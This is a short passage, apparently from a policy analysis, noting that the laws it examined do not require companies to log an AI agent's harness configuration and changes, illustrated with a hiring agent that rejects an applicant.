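None of the laws examined requires a common record of an agent's harness. They don't require a company to save the full configuration at the start and end of each run, or to list every material change with its requester and authorisation. A hiring company could document every tool its agent might use and still be unable to tell which ones the agent had when it rejected a particular applicant.
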